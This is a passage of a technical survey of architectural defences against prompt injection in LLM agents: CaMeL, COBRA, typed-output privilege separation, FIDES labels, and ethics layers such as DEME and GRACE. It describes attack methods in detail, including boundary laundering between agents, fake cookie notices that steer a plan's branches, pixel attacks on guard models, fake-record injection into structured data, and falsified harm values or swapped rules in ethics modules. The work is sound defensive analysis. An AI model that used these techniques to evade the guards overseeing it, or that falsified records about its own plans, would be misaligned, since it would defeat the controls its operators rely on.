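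The new protocol gives each agent a message that its privileged model may read and a set of values that the model can refer to only by name. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their labels when they pass between agents. In tests with five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the new protocol. All of the attacks that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The 0.2% probably understates the danger, since AgentDojo's attacks were written for single agents and weren't designed to cross from one agent to another.

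### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case for a fixed program. Foerster and colleagues made this work by having the privileged model repeat one pattern throughout its plan. The vision model first describes the screen. A separate call to a quarantined model then checks whether the description meets a condition that the privileged model wrote in advance. The program clicks or types only after this check.

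If a user asks for this month's weather forecast for Manchester, the plan first checks whether a browser is open and opens one if necessary. It then checks whether the browser already shows a weather site and searches for one if it doesn't. If a click has no effect, the plan tries a different description of the button. About half the steps in a typical plan are fallbacks that never run. Many of them, such as closing cookie notices or recovering from failed clicks, are needed for almost every website, so the researchers put them in the planner's standing instructions. On 60 tasks, adding this guidance raised the share solved within three attempts from 18% to 58%.

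Foerster and colleagues reran the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without any defence, with a limit of 15 steps, this time separating the planner from the vision model. The new design solved 62 of them in up to five attempts, which gives the figure of 57% retained performance, but only 31, or 28%, on the first attempt.

The reported improvement for small models needs the same caution. UI-TARS, a small open model, scored 24.4% on the whole benchmark by itself and 29.0% with a separate planner and three attempts. On the first attempt, the score with the planner works out at 22.0%, slightly below the model's score by itself. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, a smaller increase than CaMeL's on AgentDojo.

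### Screen content that selects the branch

A plan with 40 branches gives an attacker 40 places to influence which path it takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count influencing the choice of branch as a violation of *control-flow integrity*, the property that a system carries out only steps from a plan based on trusted information. CaMeL has this property, which is weaker than non-interference. Non-interference would also require the choice of path to be independent of the screen.

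The fake cookie notice works because nearly every plan for a browser task includes a routine check for cookie notices, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user wants. Each check applies to whatever is on the screen at that moment, so the fake notice can appear on a later page. Foerster and colleagues expect it to be much harder to steer a plan through several steps that are specific to one task, such as a bank transfer.

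The researchers tried two other safeguards in place of CaMeL's policies, which can't judge a click. One compares the vision model's answer with the browser's internal description of the page. This stopped fake notices in simple banner adverts, which the description labels as advertising. It failed for adverts that contain their own web code, because the attacker's notice then replaces the label. The other safeguard asks a second vision model whether the answer makes sense. To defeat it, the researchers altered the pixels of a banner on a medical website. UI-TARS then clicked the link to a particular drug instead of the natural products database that the task called for, and gave a plausible reason. This attack requires access to the model's weights, which are public for UI-TARS. Adding the second model also raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

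*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on a larger scale, with a benchmark of 101 tasks, and proposed a stricter design. In the cases that ordinary computer-use agents could run, branch steering succeeded 94.4% of the time against an agent without separation and 89.5% of the time against the two-model design. Fixing the plan in advance therefore does little to stop an attacker who uses only the steps already in it.

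Their system, COBRA, brings back policies by checking the network request that a click causes instead of the click itself. Before the agent sees any web page, the planner assigns limits to each branch, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. Ordinary software then blocks any request outside those limits. None of the 199 attacks in the benchmark succeeded, and COBRA kept 97% of the two-model design's performance on harmless tasks. The test favours COBRA somewhat, because an attack counts as successful if the harmful action violates the limits in force, and COBRA's software exists to block such actions.

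On WASP, a benchmark by other researchers, COBRA's protection depended on how detailed its limits were. When the limits specified only which sites the agent could contact, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded, all through unauthorised actions on a permitted site. With an approved list of each site's operations, none succeeded. Few websites publish such a list, and the lists COBRA generated automatically covered every necessary operation for only about 70% of tasks. Across 361 desktop tasks with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 also solved fewer when it filled both roles in COBRA (38.8%) than as an ordinary agent (51.0%).

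Even detailed limits do not catch some false values. Suppose the user sets a maximum price for a purchase, but the shop's checkout request contains only product numbers. COBRA then has to take the price from the screen, where an advert or a customer review can display a different one.

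## Passing only numbers, yes/no values and fixed options

CaMeL's privileged model never reads what its program finds, so it can't plan a job in which the next step depends on what a stranger wrote. Fixing a reported bug is one such job, because the steps depend on which bug the report describes. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) loosen the Dual LLM pattern for these jobs in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*. Their privileged model may read the quarantined model's answers only if they contain no free text.

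### Four permitted types

The quarantined model may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. It can combine several of these in one record. Any other text has to stay in an opaque variable, as in the Dual LLM pattern.

The design bars strings because they can carry instructions. It allows choices from a list because an attacker can't write the options, which is also why Willison allowed fixed labels.

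Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't convey a command. This is convincing for a single line number in a 300-line file, but less so for a list of integers of unlimited length, which could spell out a sentence with one number per letter. A developer can prevent this by limiting the range of each number and the length of the list.

### Three agents, rebuilt

The first agent shops online. An undefended version reads customer reviews with the rest of the product page, so a competitor can plant an injection in a review to drive the agent away from a product. In the rebuilt version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged model uses the median of each score and the number of reviews.

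Taking the median limits how much a single review can change the result. Suppose five reviews score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 for support. If an injection changes one of the 9s to 0, the median is still 8, whereas the average falls from 8.2 to 6.4. To control the median, the attacker needs three of the five reviews. Jacob and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker controls most of a product's reviews. However, someone who buys fake reviews might manage it for a product with few real ones, and wouldn't need an injection.

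The second agent arranges meetings by email. The undefended version has the other party's emails and the user's calendar in the same prompt, so an injection can make it send the calendar to the other party. In the rebuilt version, the quarantined model reads the emails but has no access to the calendar. It returns the proposed times, each chosen from a fixed list of slots. The privileged model compares these times with the calendar, then books a meeting or suggests other slots. A third model writes the reply from the user's request and the new times.

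An invitation usually also has a topic or a video link. The quarantined model stores these in an opaque variable, and the system copies them into the calendar entry. The privileged model reads the calendar, so if it is shown the descriptions of old entries when it schedules the next meeting, an instruction from an earlier invitation could reach it as text. The tests didn't cover this, since each one dealt with a single email exchange.

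The third agent fixes bugs. The quarantined model reads the report and a read-only copy of the code, then returns a list of line numbers and a number giving the file's position in the project's sorted file list, so not even a file name passes through the channel. Ordinary code checks the record and adds settings such as the command for running the tests. The privileged model then looks for a bug near those lines, writes a fix and tests it, without seeing the report.

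| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, rebuilt | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

Jacob and colleagues used 500 shopping requests, 100 email exchanges and 247 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. The small gains in the first two rows mean little, since one percentage point in the scheduling test is a single meeting.

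The bug-fixing agent lost more than two thirds of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the missing context. For example, a bug report might explain that the program shows dates before 1970 one day late, but the record only shows where the fault is, so the privileged model has to work out what the code should have done. Adding a field for the type of bug, chosen from a fixed list, might recover some of the loss. *Twin Agent* (2026) likewise describes agents that commit to a plan at the start as less suitable for software engineering.

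The zero success rates apply only to the attacks tested. For the bug-fixing agent, an attack succeeded if it got the agent to create an unrelated file, which an attacker can't request using only a file number and line numbers. A false bug report could still send the privileged model to the lines that check passwords and lead it to "repair" code that works. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for a trading agent that follows social media. An attacker who floods the site with negative posts about a company can mislead the agent without injecting any instructions.

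### Labels on the conversation

The calendar problem arises because the system stores an outsider's text and later reads it as the user's own. FIDES, the Microsoft system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, deals with this by labelling all the data an agent handles. An *integrity label* marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality label* marks it as public or secret, or lists who may read it.

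When FIDES combines data, it combines the labels much as CaMeL does. But CaMeL writes the whole program first, whereas FIDES lets the privileged model choose one tool, look at the result and then choose the next. The conversation therefore needs a label of its own, which changes with every message:

new label of the conversation = old label ⊔ label of the message

The symbol ⊔ is the *join*, the least restrictive label that covers both labels. If the user's request is trusted and the model then reads a stranger's email, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every tool call the model proposes afterwards, because nobody can tell which parts of the conversation influenced the call. Data a tool writes also gets a label covering everything the call depended on. In the formal model, an outsider's meeting description would therefore still be untrusted when the agent next opened the calendar.

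As in CaMeL, ordinary code checks a policy before each tool call. One policy allows actions with real consequences only if they come from trusted data. Another allows data to be sent only to people who are allowed to read it. This second policy limits what an action can leak, but doesn't stop an injection from choosing the action.

With these rules alone, one untrusted email would block most useful actions for the rest of the conversation. FIDES avoids this by hiding content in variables only when that content would make the conversation's label more restrictive. If an email's date is trusted but its body is not, the model sees the date but gets a variable name in place of the body, whereas the Dual LLM pattern would hide both.

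### A yes or no from a hidden email

Sometimes the privileged model needs some information about the hidden content. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the assistant to check the latest three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can do this with a *constrained query*, in which a quarantined model reads the variable and must answer in a format the privileged model specifies.

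| Step | What the privileged model sees | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the emails | variable names | trusted |
| 2. Ask whether any email requests a meeting, yes or no | the name of the answer | trusted |
| 3. Open the answer | "yes" | untrusted, but only a yes/no value |
| 4. Have the quarantined model extract the meeting's details | the name of the details | unchanged |
| 5. Create the entry from those details | a confirmation | unchanged |

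A strict policy would block step 5, because the decision to create the entry depends on an untrusted answer. FIDES therefore includes the answer's type in the answer's label and ranks types by how much information they can hold. A yes/no value ranks lowest, followed by a choice from a list, then a string. A policy can then allow an action based on an untrusted yes/no value but block one based on an untrusted string.

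In Jacob and colleagues' design, the developer decides in advance which questions the quarantined model may answer. FIDES leaves this to the privileged model, which makes it more flexible but harder to write policies for. A FIDES label records that an answer was a yes or a no, but not what the question was. "Does this email request a meeting?" and "Should the user pay this bill?" produce the same label, although a wrong answer to the second could do far more harm. Two yes/no values combined also get the same label as one, so after ten questions an attacker may have influenced ten bits while the label still indicates a yes/no value.

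### What the guarantee covers

FIDES guarantees a property called *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than non-interference. Take the steps that an agent carried out in one run, and write g for their combined effect on the stored data. Now take two possible states of the data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

where =ₗ means that the public parts are the same. The secrets may not change what the same steps make public, but they may change which steps the agent takes.

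Suppose an assistant reads a confidential sales report and posts a public party invitation only if sales went up. The invitation contains nothing from the report, so explicit secrecy holds, but anyone who sees it can infer that sales rose. Non-interference would forbid this, but according to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, it would also forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret. The security model also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

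The policies tested also did not cover attacks that change only the text of an answer, such as an injection that makes the assistant praise a particular hotel. The label would still mark such text as untrusted, so an application could block it or warn the user.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

The Microsoft researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test CaMeL, and compared it with an ordinary agent, with and without policy checks. The completion rates below are simple averages of the four suites without attacks, calculated from the paper's results. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged not to be real injections, including attacks that only changed text and calls that a policy had blocked but the benchmark still counted as successes.

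| System | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The policy checks stop the attacks in either design, and hiding content recovers some of the lost usefulness. With o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, FIDES lost about 6 points to the extra work with variables and another 17 to the policies. Some of the second loss is intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are meant to prevent. FIDES helped most on Slack tasks, where o1 completed 54.3% with FIDES and 17.1% as an ordinary agent with the same checks.

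The test favours FIDES in one respect. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, whereas a company would have to decide which fields outsiders can write to without knowing where an attack will come from. The tested version left out enforced output formats because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them. The zero in the table is therefore evidence for labels and policies, but not much evidence about how safe it is to act on small typed answers.

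When a policy blocks an agent's action, the agent has to ask the user for approval or give up. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measured how often a person had to step in. Tracking labels reduced these requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 compared with a basic agent without labels, at the same task completion rate. PRUDENTIA, a system built on FIDES that uses the labels when planning, reduced them by a factor of up to 2.9 with the model o3-mini.

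### One supplier email, three schemas

Suppose a supplier writes to tell a shop that an order of 40 lamps will arrive on 21 March instead of 7 March because of a strike, and offers to send 15 straight away. The decision layer is a language model that can accept the new date, cancel the order, buy from another supplier or ask a member of staff. It can also look up the shop's own orders.

The reading model could pass on a short summary, or it could fill in a record with the order, the new date and a free-text field for the reason. In a fully typed record, the order comes from the shop's list of open orders, the date must fall within the next 90 days, the reason is "strike", "shortage", "transport" or "other", and a yes/no field shows whether the email needs a reply from staff.

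| What the decision layer receives | Attacks that remain | Tasks that become impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text summary | instructions anywhere in the summary, false facts, steering towards a harmful permitted action | none, if the summary includes the relevant details |
| Record with a free-text reason | instructions in the reason, false orders or dates, steering towards a harmful permitted action | few, since the reason field can hold almost anything |
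| Fully typed record | false orders, dates or reasons, steering towards a harmful permitted action | accepting the 15 lamps, negotiating a price, answering an unforeseen question |

For a language model, the record with a free-text reason is only slightly safer than the summary, because an attacker who controls the reading model can leave the order and the date alone and write an instruction in the reason field. The typed fields do let ordinary code reject a delivery date in the past. The shop could get more protection by showing the reason to staff and withholding it from the decision layer. The model there would then see only typed fields, though the text could still mislead staff.

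With 20 open orders, the fully typed record has 14,400 possible values, or just under 14 bits, which is enough to do damage. A competitor who forges the supplier's address could announce a delay of 80 days, and the model might cancel the order. Every field would be valid, and the email wouldn't have to contain an instruction. The shop could confirm long delays by calling the supplier on the number it has on file, or never cancel an order because of an email alone.

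The typed record has no field for the supplier's real offer of 15 lamps. A field for the number of lamps available now would fix that, but the developer would have had to anticipate split deliveries. The yes/no field for a reply passes some of the remaining cases to staff. Attackers can also set it to "yes", but that mostly wastes staff time.

The shop also has to create the lists of options itself. If the reading model could add reasons or field names from the email, an attacker could put instructions in them.

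### A valid format and a true value

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, recommends similar restrictions on the data passed between an agent's steps. It suggests fixed schemas, lists of options and required field names to remove the free-form channels that can carry instructions. This works only if the schema has no free-text fields. The record with the free-text reason has a fixed schema and required field names, but its reason field can still carry instructions. The guide also advises developers to keep human approval for tool calls switched on, and acknowledges that structured outputs and isolation don't fully remove the risk.

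Even a perfect schema controls only the form of a value. Several companies enforce schemas through *constrained decoding*, which at each step excludes any token that would break the format. This ensures that a delivery date is a date, but not that it is the right one. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tested extraction from complex documents, found that accuracy can fall when a provider enforces the schema, even if the output is valid. For US company filings, with a schema of 369 fields, the enforced modes produced no valid output. *LLMStructBench* (2026) scores valid structure and correct values separately because valid output can contain wrong values. Both benchmarks measure ordinary mistakes, without an attacker.

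There seems to be no published measurement from 2026 of how often attackers can get false values through extraction with an enforced output schema. The closest work, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), tests how models read structured data, before any schema applies to their answers. It asked models simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment on a page, and counted how often they returned data that an attacker had planted. The attacker writes a comment containing characters that look like the end of a field, followed by what looks like another record. A normal program would treat all of this as part of the comment, but a language model may mistake the fake record for a real one. An output schema that requires a name would accept the attacker's name. One defence in the study adds a random six-character code to the real field names and tells the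 model to trust only fields with that code. Another removes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields.

Attackers can also use office files to plant a false value. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) built documents that look different to a person than to a model, and tested them on four chat assistants and four coding agents. Some contain text that people can't see, and others contain visible text that the software never passes to the model. Word files, for instance, store footnotes separately from the main text, and some programs extract only the main text. If the supplier's letter gives one delivery date in the body and corrects it in a footnote, the reading model may return the first date while a member of staff sees both.

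## Ethics modules that read only structured facts

In some systems, the record describes what a proposed action would do to people, and the decision layer evaluates the action from that description alone. One example is DEME ("Democratically Governed Ethics Modules"), the ethics layer of ErisML, a Python library by Andrew Bond of San José State University. Version 0.1.0 came out in January 2026, according to the library's download page, piwheels' *erisml* (2026).

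Bond publishes the library himself. The *ErisML* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, contains the project's own description and cites only one journal article, which was still under review. DEME seems to have had no independent evaluation so far.

### From a contractor's report to a verdict

Suppose a housing association uses a language model to read reports from contractors, and one contractor wants to shut off the heating in a block of flats for two days in January. In DEME, a *domain service*, which here contains the language model, turns the available information into a record called EthicalFacts for each option. A set of ethics modules then judges each record. According to a separate PyPI page for the library, the modules reason over EthicalFacts and "never raw domain data", so none of them receives the contractor's report.

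The record covers nine areas, including consequences, rights, fairness, privacy and the reliability of the information. Bond's outline of it has 18 fields, of which seven hold decimal numbers, two hold yes/no values, and nine hold text or lists of text, such as the consent status or the duties involved. The text in these fields can't act as instructions to a module written in ordinary code, but a module can be any Python object with the right interface, including one that passes the text to a language model.

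The library's sample safety module uses a single number from the record, the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − expected harm

It then converts the score into one of five verdicts.

| Expected harm | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | 0.80 or more | strongly prefer |
| above 0.20, up to 0.40 | 0.60 to just under 0.80 | prefer |
| above 0.40, up to 0.60 | 0.40 to just under 0.60 | neutral |
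| above 0.60, up to 0.80 | 0.20 to just under 0.40 | avoid |
| above 0.80 | under 0.20 | forbid |

An honest report mentions that many of the tenants are over 80, and the reading model puts the expected harm at 0.70. The score is 0.30 and the verdict is "avoid". If the contractor leaves out the tenants' ages, or hides an injection in the report, and the reading model enters 0.15 instead, the score rises to 0.85 and the verdict becomes "strongly prefer". The module works as written in both cases, so keeping the report away from it doesn't prevent this kind of false-value attack.

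Near a threshold, a much smaller change is enough. Lowering the harm from 0.81 to 0.79 turns "forbid" into "avoid", which can lift a veto.

### How DEME combines the verdicts

A governance step combines the modules' judgements, using weights that reflect how much say each stakeholder has. Some modules have a *hard veto*, which rules out an option regardless of how the other modules score it. The configuration can give some considerations priority over others and break ties in favour of the status quo. Version 2.0 sorts the modules into five tiers. The top tier holds "constitutional" modules that users can't remove, and a lower one holds modules whose judgements are only advisory. The default weights come from 20,000 letters to the American advice column Dear Abby.

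Suppose the housing association gives the safety module a weight of 0.6 and a tenants' rights module a weight of 0.4, and the rights module scores the heating plan at 0.50. The combined score is

0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.38

With the false harm value it becomes

0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.71

On the sample module's scale, the plan goes from "avoid" to "prefer". If the rights module vetoes any shut-off that the tenants haven't agreed to, the attack becomes harder, because the contractor has to falsify the consent field as well as lower the reported harm.

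How much this helps depends on where the fields come from. If the association takes the consent status from its own tenant database, the contractor can't change it by writing a report. If one reading model fills in every field from the same report, a single injection can change them all, so ten modules offer little more protection than one.

The library's hospital demo has the same weakness. It compares three options: giving care to a critically ill patient with chest pain, giving it to a more stable patient, or allocating it in a way that discriminates and violates rights. One of the library's tests confirms that the triage module forbids options that violate rights, but the module can do this only if the violation is in the record.

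Another test confirms that DEME skips an option if the domain service raises an error while building that option's record. This keeps one faulty record from stopping the whole program, but it opens a side channel like the one created by the stalled reading model at the refund desk. An attacker who can trigger an error while the service builds the first patient's record removes that patient from the comparison. For decisions like this one, a missing record should probably stop the decision and bring in a member of staff.

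DEME's record includes a confidence value and a list of known gaps so that modules can account for doubt, and the triage module lowers its score when uncertainty is high. But if the reading model rates its own confidence, an injection can raise that value too. Ordinary code could more safely set the confidence based on the source of the information. A harm estimate based only on the contractor's report would then get low confidence, whatever the report contained. This would add something like CaMeL's source labels to the record.

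### What the invariance tests check

The library's best-developed tests concern consistency. Bond wants an ethics module to give the same verdict when only the description of a case changes, a requirement he calls the Bond Invariance Principle. The aim is uncontroversial. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) argues that duty-based, consequence-based and virtue-based ethics all assume that moral commitments don't vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations.

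Write J for the module's judgement, x for the case and T for a change in its presentation. The test requires

J(T(x)) = J(x)

for every T that the developer has declared harmless. The demo reorders the options, renames them, changes the units and paraphrases the evidence, and the verdict has to stay the same each time. It also removes the discrimination from a case to see what happens. This changes a fact, so the verdict may change too, and the software records neither a pass nor a failure.

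The contractor's false harm value is also a changed fact, so the tests rightly don't require the same verdict. A safety module that gave one answer for harms of 0.70 and 0.15 would be useless. But a module can therefore pass every invariance test and still approve the heating plan because of a false number. PyPI lists "non-gameable" among the properties that the framework can test, and defines it as resistance to exploitation "via redescription". That definition covers a contractor who describes the same facts in more flattering words, but not one who lies about them.

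A module that never reads the evidence easily passes even the test with paraphrased evidence, because the same record always gives the same verdict. Passing doesn't show whether the reading model would produce the same record from two differently worded reports. To test that, a developer would have to paraphrase the original documents and run the whole system on them.

A larger set of tests produces a score called the Bond Index. It applies 18 kinds of change at five strengths to 100 scenarios. (The project gives a total of 10,500 tests per system, although these figures multiply to 9,000.) If v is the share of tests in which the decision changes noticeably, the index is

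Bd = −log(1 − v)

Bond tried it on five simple programs built to behave in known ways. A program that chose at random scored 0.61, which corresponds to a change in about 46% of tests if the logarithm is natural. A program designed to be ideal scored 0.

The ideal program gets its perfect score partly by deleting everything in brackets from the names of the options. In these tests, the brackets contain added phrases such as "highly uncertain", which the suite treats as changes of wording only, but in a real case such a phrase could be a true warning. The program would also still rely on whatever harm values it received.

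Two of the 18 changes alter numbers. One multiplies all the scores by a constant and the other adds random noise. The project classes both as stress tests, because they can legitimately change the outcome. Random noise is a weak simulation of an attack, because an attacker would choose the number that gets a plan past the threshold. The project's guide to the index still recommends deployment for any system that scores below 0.01, a standard that the ideal program meets.

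The project's documentation also lists a design called the Grand Unified AI Safety Stack, whose summary mentions cryptographic attestation and a zero-trust architecture. Attestation can show where a record came from, but not whether 0.15 was a fair estimate of the harm to the tenants.

### GRACE: moral rules applied to a patient's message

DEME's modules can't read the original text, but some ethics layers can. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, separate moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals. They object that most current agents do both inside one opaque model, so nobody can inspect the moral part or contest it. GRACE, the "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt", divides the work among three components:

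- The *moral module* uses explicit logical rules to work out which types of action are permissible.
- The *decision-making module* contains the original agent, which picks a specific action of a permitted type.
- The *guard* checks that action and can block it.

Leaving out each component's internal memory, the process is

permitted = Moral(o)

proposed = Agent(permitted, o)

executed = Guard(proposed, permitted, o)

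where o is the observation, for example a message from a patient. It appears in all three lines. GRACE keeps the moral rules separate from the agent's goals, but it doesn't keep outside text away from any component. The paper mentions an optional filter that would hide morally relevant details from the agent. The moral module would still receive them.

Each rule in the moral module links a fact to a type of action, and some rules take priority over others. Jahn and colleagues describe an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules: protect private information, and follow the patient's explicit wishes, which take priority over privacy. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The location is private, so the rules permit only actions that protect it, and the assistant does nothing.

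A *moral advisor*, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, reviews the case. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. GRACE adds this as a new rule and ranks it above privacy.

| Message | Rules in force | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| The patient announces the plan | privacy, wishes | protect the location |
| The same message after the correction | privacy, wishes, reporting harm | report the risk |
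| The patient also asks the assistant not to intervene | privacy, wishes, reporting harm | report the risk or respect the wish |

In the last row, one more sentence from the patient widens what the assistant may do. The rules don't rank the patient's wishes against reporting harm, so the agent chooses between them. In the paper's example, it decides to report.

The rule about wishes accepts any wish that the system attributes to the patient. Suppose someone else gets into the patient's account and asks the assistant to send the patient's location to a phone number. The rules would permit it, because patients may waive their own privacy and so their wishes outrank it. This isn't a prompt injection, because a patient's wish is a legitimate reason and the logic treats it as one. But the rules don't test who typed the message, so the system would have to check the sender's identity by some means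 other than the text.

The guard might still stop the message. In the therapy example, it can reject a call to report the risk if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service. If ordinary code compares the number with a fixed list, nothing in the conversation can change the result. But Jahn and colleagues also allow neural components to interpret observations for the guard, though its core remains symbolic. If such a component reads a web page to find out who owns a number, an attacker who can write on that page can make a private number look like a crisis line, and the guard would then apply its rule correctly to false information.

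The paper illustrates GRACE with examples and doesn't measure its resistance to attacks. Proof-of-concept versions exist for reinforcement learning and language models, and a full implementation is under development. Jahn and colleagues plan to evaluate its robustness and how much it reduces performance. They name "oversight hacking" as one of the problems the modular design would let researchers study.

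### Tests that change the facts

*ERTS* (Chaudhari, 2026), a paper on the Ethical Robustness Testing System, comes closer to measuring the effect of a false record. The system describes the options in a moral dilemma with numbers between 0 and 1 and changes those numbers instead of the text. It has 22 such numbers, including harm to others, discrimination, deception and benefit, and each scenario uses 7 to 12 of them.

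Each change follows the formula

new value = old value + change × strength + noise

with the result cut off at 0 and 1. The noise is optional. No number may move by more than 0.5, and the changes may add up to no more than 2.0. Related numbers must also move in a sensible way, so if harm to others rises, welfare can't rise with it. The contractor's change from 0.70 to 0.15 would be slightly too large. A drop to 0.20 would be allowed, and DEME's sample module would still answer "strongly prefer".

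Chaudhari applied 17 kinds of change to 50 scenarios from areas such as healthcare, driving, hiring and finance. Each scenario offers two actions. Chaudhari tested each of six models on five randomly chosen changes per scenario, for 1,500 cases in total. Four of the models were simple decision procedures, such as a rule-based one that picks the action with the smallest weighted sum of harms. The other two were language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

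| Model | Decisions unchanged | Resisted changes to fairness values | Resisted degraded information | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.940 |
| Rule-based | 96.4% | 96% | 88% | 0.907 |
| Learning-based | 95.6% | 90% | 80% | 0.901 |
| Virtue ethics | 95.6% | 88% | 88% | 0.900 |
| RLHF | 91.2% | 72% | 76% | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.2 | 78.0% | 60% | 65% | 0.737 |

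Only Gemini and the rule-based model passed the paper's own assessment of fitness for use. The others had too many critical failures, which include confident decisions that flip after a mild change. The paper's table of resistance by group of changes covers only five of the seven groups, leaving out reward manipulation and conflicts of principle.

"RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. The model called "RLHF" in the table is a decision procedure with a composite reward, and Chaudhari lists it among the structured baselines, separately from the language models. Its low score led to the suggestion that alignment training may not make a system robust, but a simplified stand-in is weak evidence for that.

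A more basic problem is that the test counts a changed decision as a failure, whereas DEME's tests exempt cases where the facts have changed. A model could therefore get a perfect score by ignoring the numbers. A decision layer that receives only the record can't detect that someone has lowered the harm from 0.70 to 0.20, and if the lower number were true, changing the decision might be right.

Gemini may have done something like this. Its prompt described the dilemma in both words and numbers, and Chaudhari acknowledges that its reasoning may have been partly independent of the numbers. Gemini chose different actions in different scenarios, so it wasn't just repeating one answer. But an ethics module that reads only the record has no description to reason from, so Gemini's result is poor evidence that such a module would resist false values.

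### Could an attacker make these changes?

The paper gives each group of changes a short real-world parallel, such as corporate spin for altered benefits and harms, or censorship for degraded information. It doesn't specify what an attacker can read or write. The contractor who plays down the danger to the tenants fits the first parallel well, and the one who leaves out their ages fits the second. Neither of them can type a number into the record, though. They write a report, and the reading model produces the numbers. The chance that a false record changes the decision is therefore a product:

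P(attack succeeds) = P(false record) × P(changed decision, given the false record)

Chaudhari's tests measured only the second factor, which for Llama was 22%, averaged over random changes of limited size. An attacker who controls the reading model can ignore those limits and choose whichever numbers work best, so the second factor could be much higher. The first factor could be low if ordinary code checks the harm estimate against a trusted source, such as the tenant database.

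The text was left unchanged because, in early experiments, replacing words such as "patient" with "subject" didn't amount to a meaningful ethical manipulation. That is a fair reason not to test synonym swaps, but a weaker reason to leave out edits by attackers, who can add false claims or remove true ones. A fuller test would make such edits to the source documents and record both the numbers the reading model returns and the final decision.

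The method could still help a designer decide which fields need protection. A program could search for the smallest change that flips each decision, instead of making random changes. If a plan's approval depends on a difference of 0.02 in expected harm, the estimate shouldn't come from the person who wants the plan approved.

### Changing the ethics layer itself

An attacker who can change the module doesn't need to falsify the record. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield studied a kind of ethical robot that predicts the consequences of its possible actions and chooses the action that is best for a human. Their three experiments showed how easily such a robot could be modified to behave competitively or even aggressively. A robot that can work out how to help someone already has most of what it needs to work out how to harm them. Vanderelst and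 Winfield still favoured building ethical robots, but they concluded that engineering alone couldn't prevent misuse and that governance backed by law was needed.

DEME's sample module shows how small the modification can be. If someone replaces "1 − expected harm" with "expected harm", a plan with an expected harm of 0.70 gets the verdict "prefer" and one with 0.15 gets "forbid", even when the record is entirely accurate. Unlike one false report, the change affects every later decision until somebody notices it.

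An attacker may not need to edit the code. DEME keeps its weights and vetoes in configuration files called profiles. Its server, which lets other programs use the ethics layer, automatically offers every profile in a certain folder. Anyone who can write to that folder can add a profile that gives the safety module almost no weight. The association could prevent this by making the folder read-only and fixing the profile in advance.

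The server also takes the EthicalFacts from the program that calls it. If that program is an agent that has read the contractor's report, an injection in the report can make it submit a false record about its own plan. The ethics modules would still not read the report, but their evidence would come from the agent they are meant to check. To prevent this, a domain service outside the agent's control would have to build the record.

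DEME can keep an audit trail in a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone later changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Investigators can detect the change if they have a copy of the latest fingerprint that the attacker couldn't alter. However, the fingerprints still match if a harm value was already false when it was first recorded.

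In GRACE, an attacker could try to change the rules through the moral advisor. Jahn and colleagues allow a human user to be the advisor. In their therapy example, a rule added by the advisor's correction takes priority over every rule that applied in the disputed case. Someone posing as the advisor could therefore object to a justified call to the emergency services and supply a rule that outranks the duty to report harm. The moral module would then apply the new rule correctly to the next patient.

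## Chrome's action checker that does not see the web page

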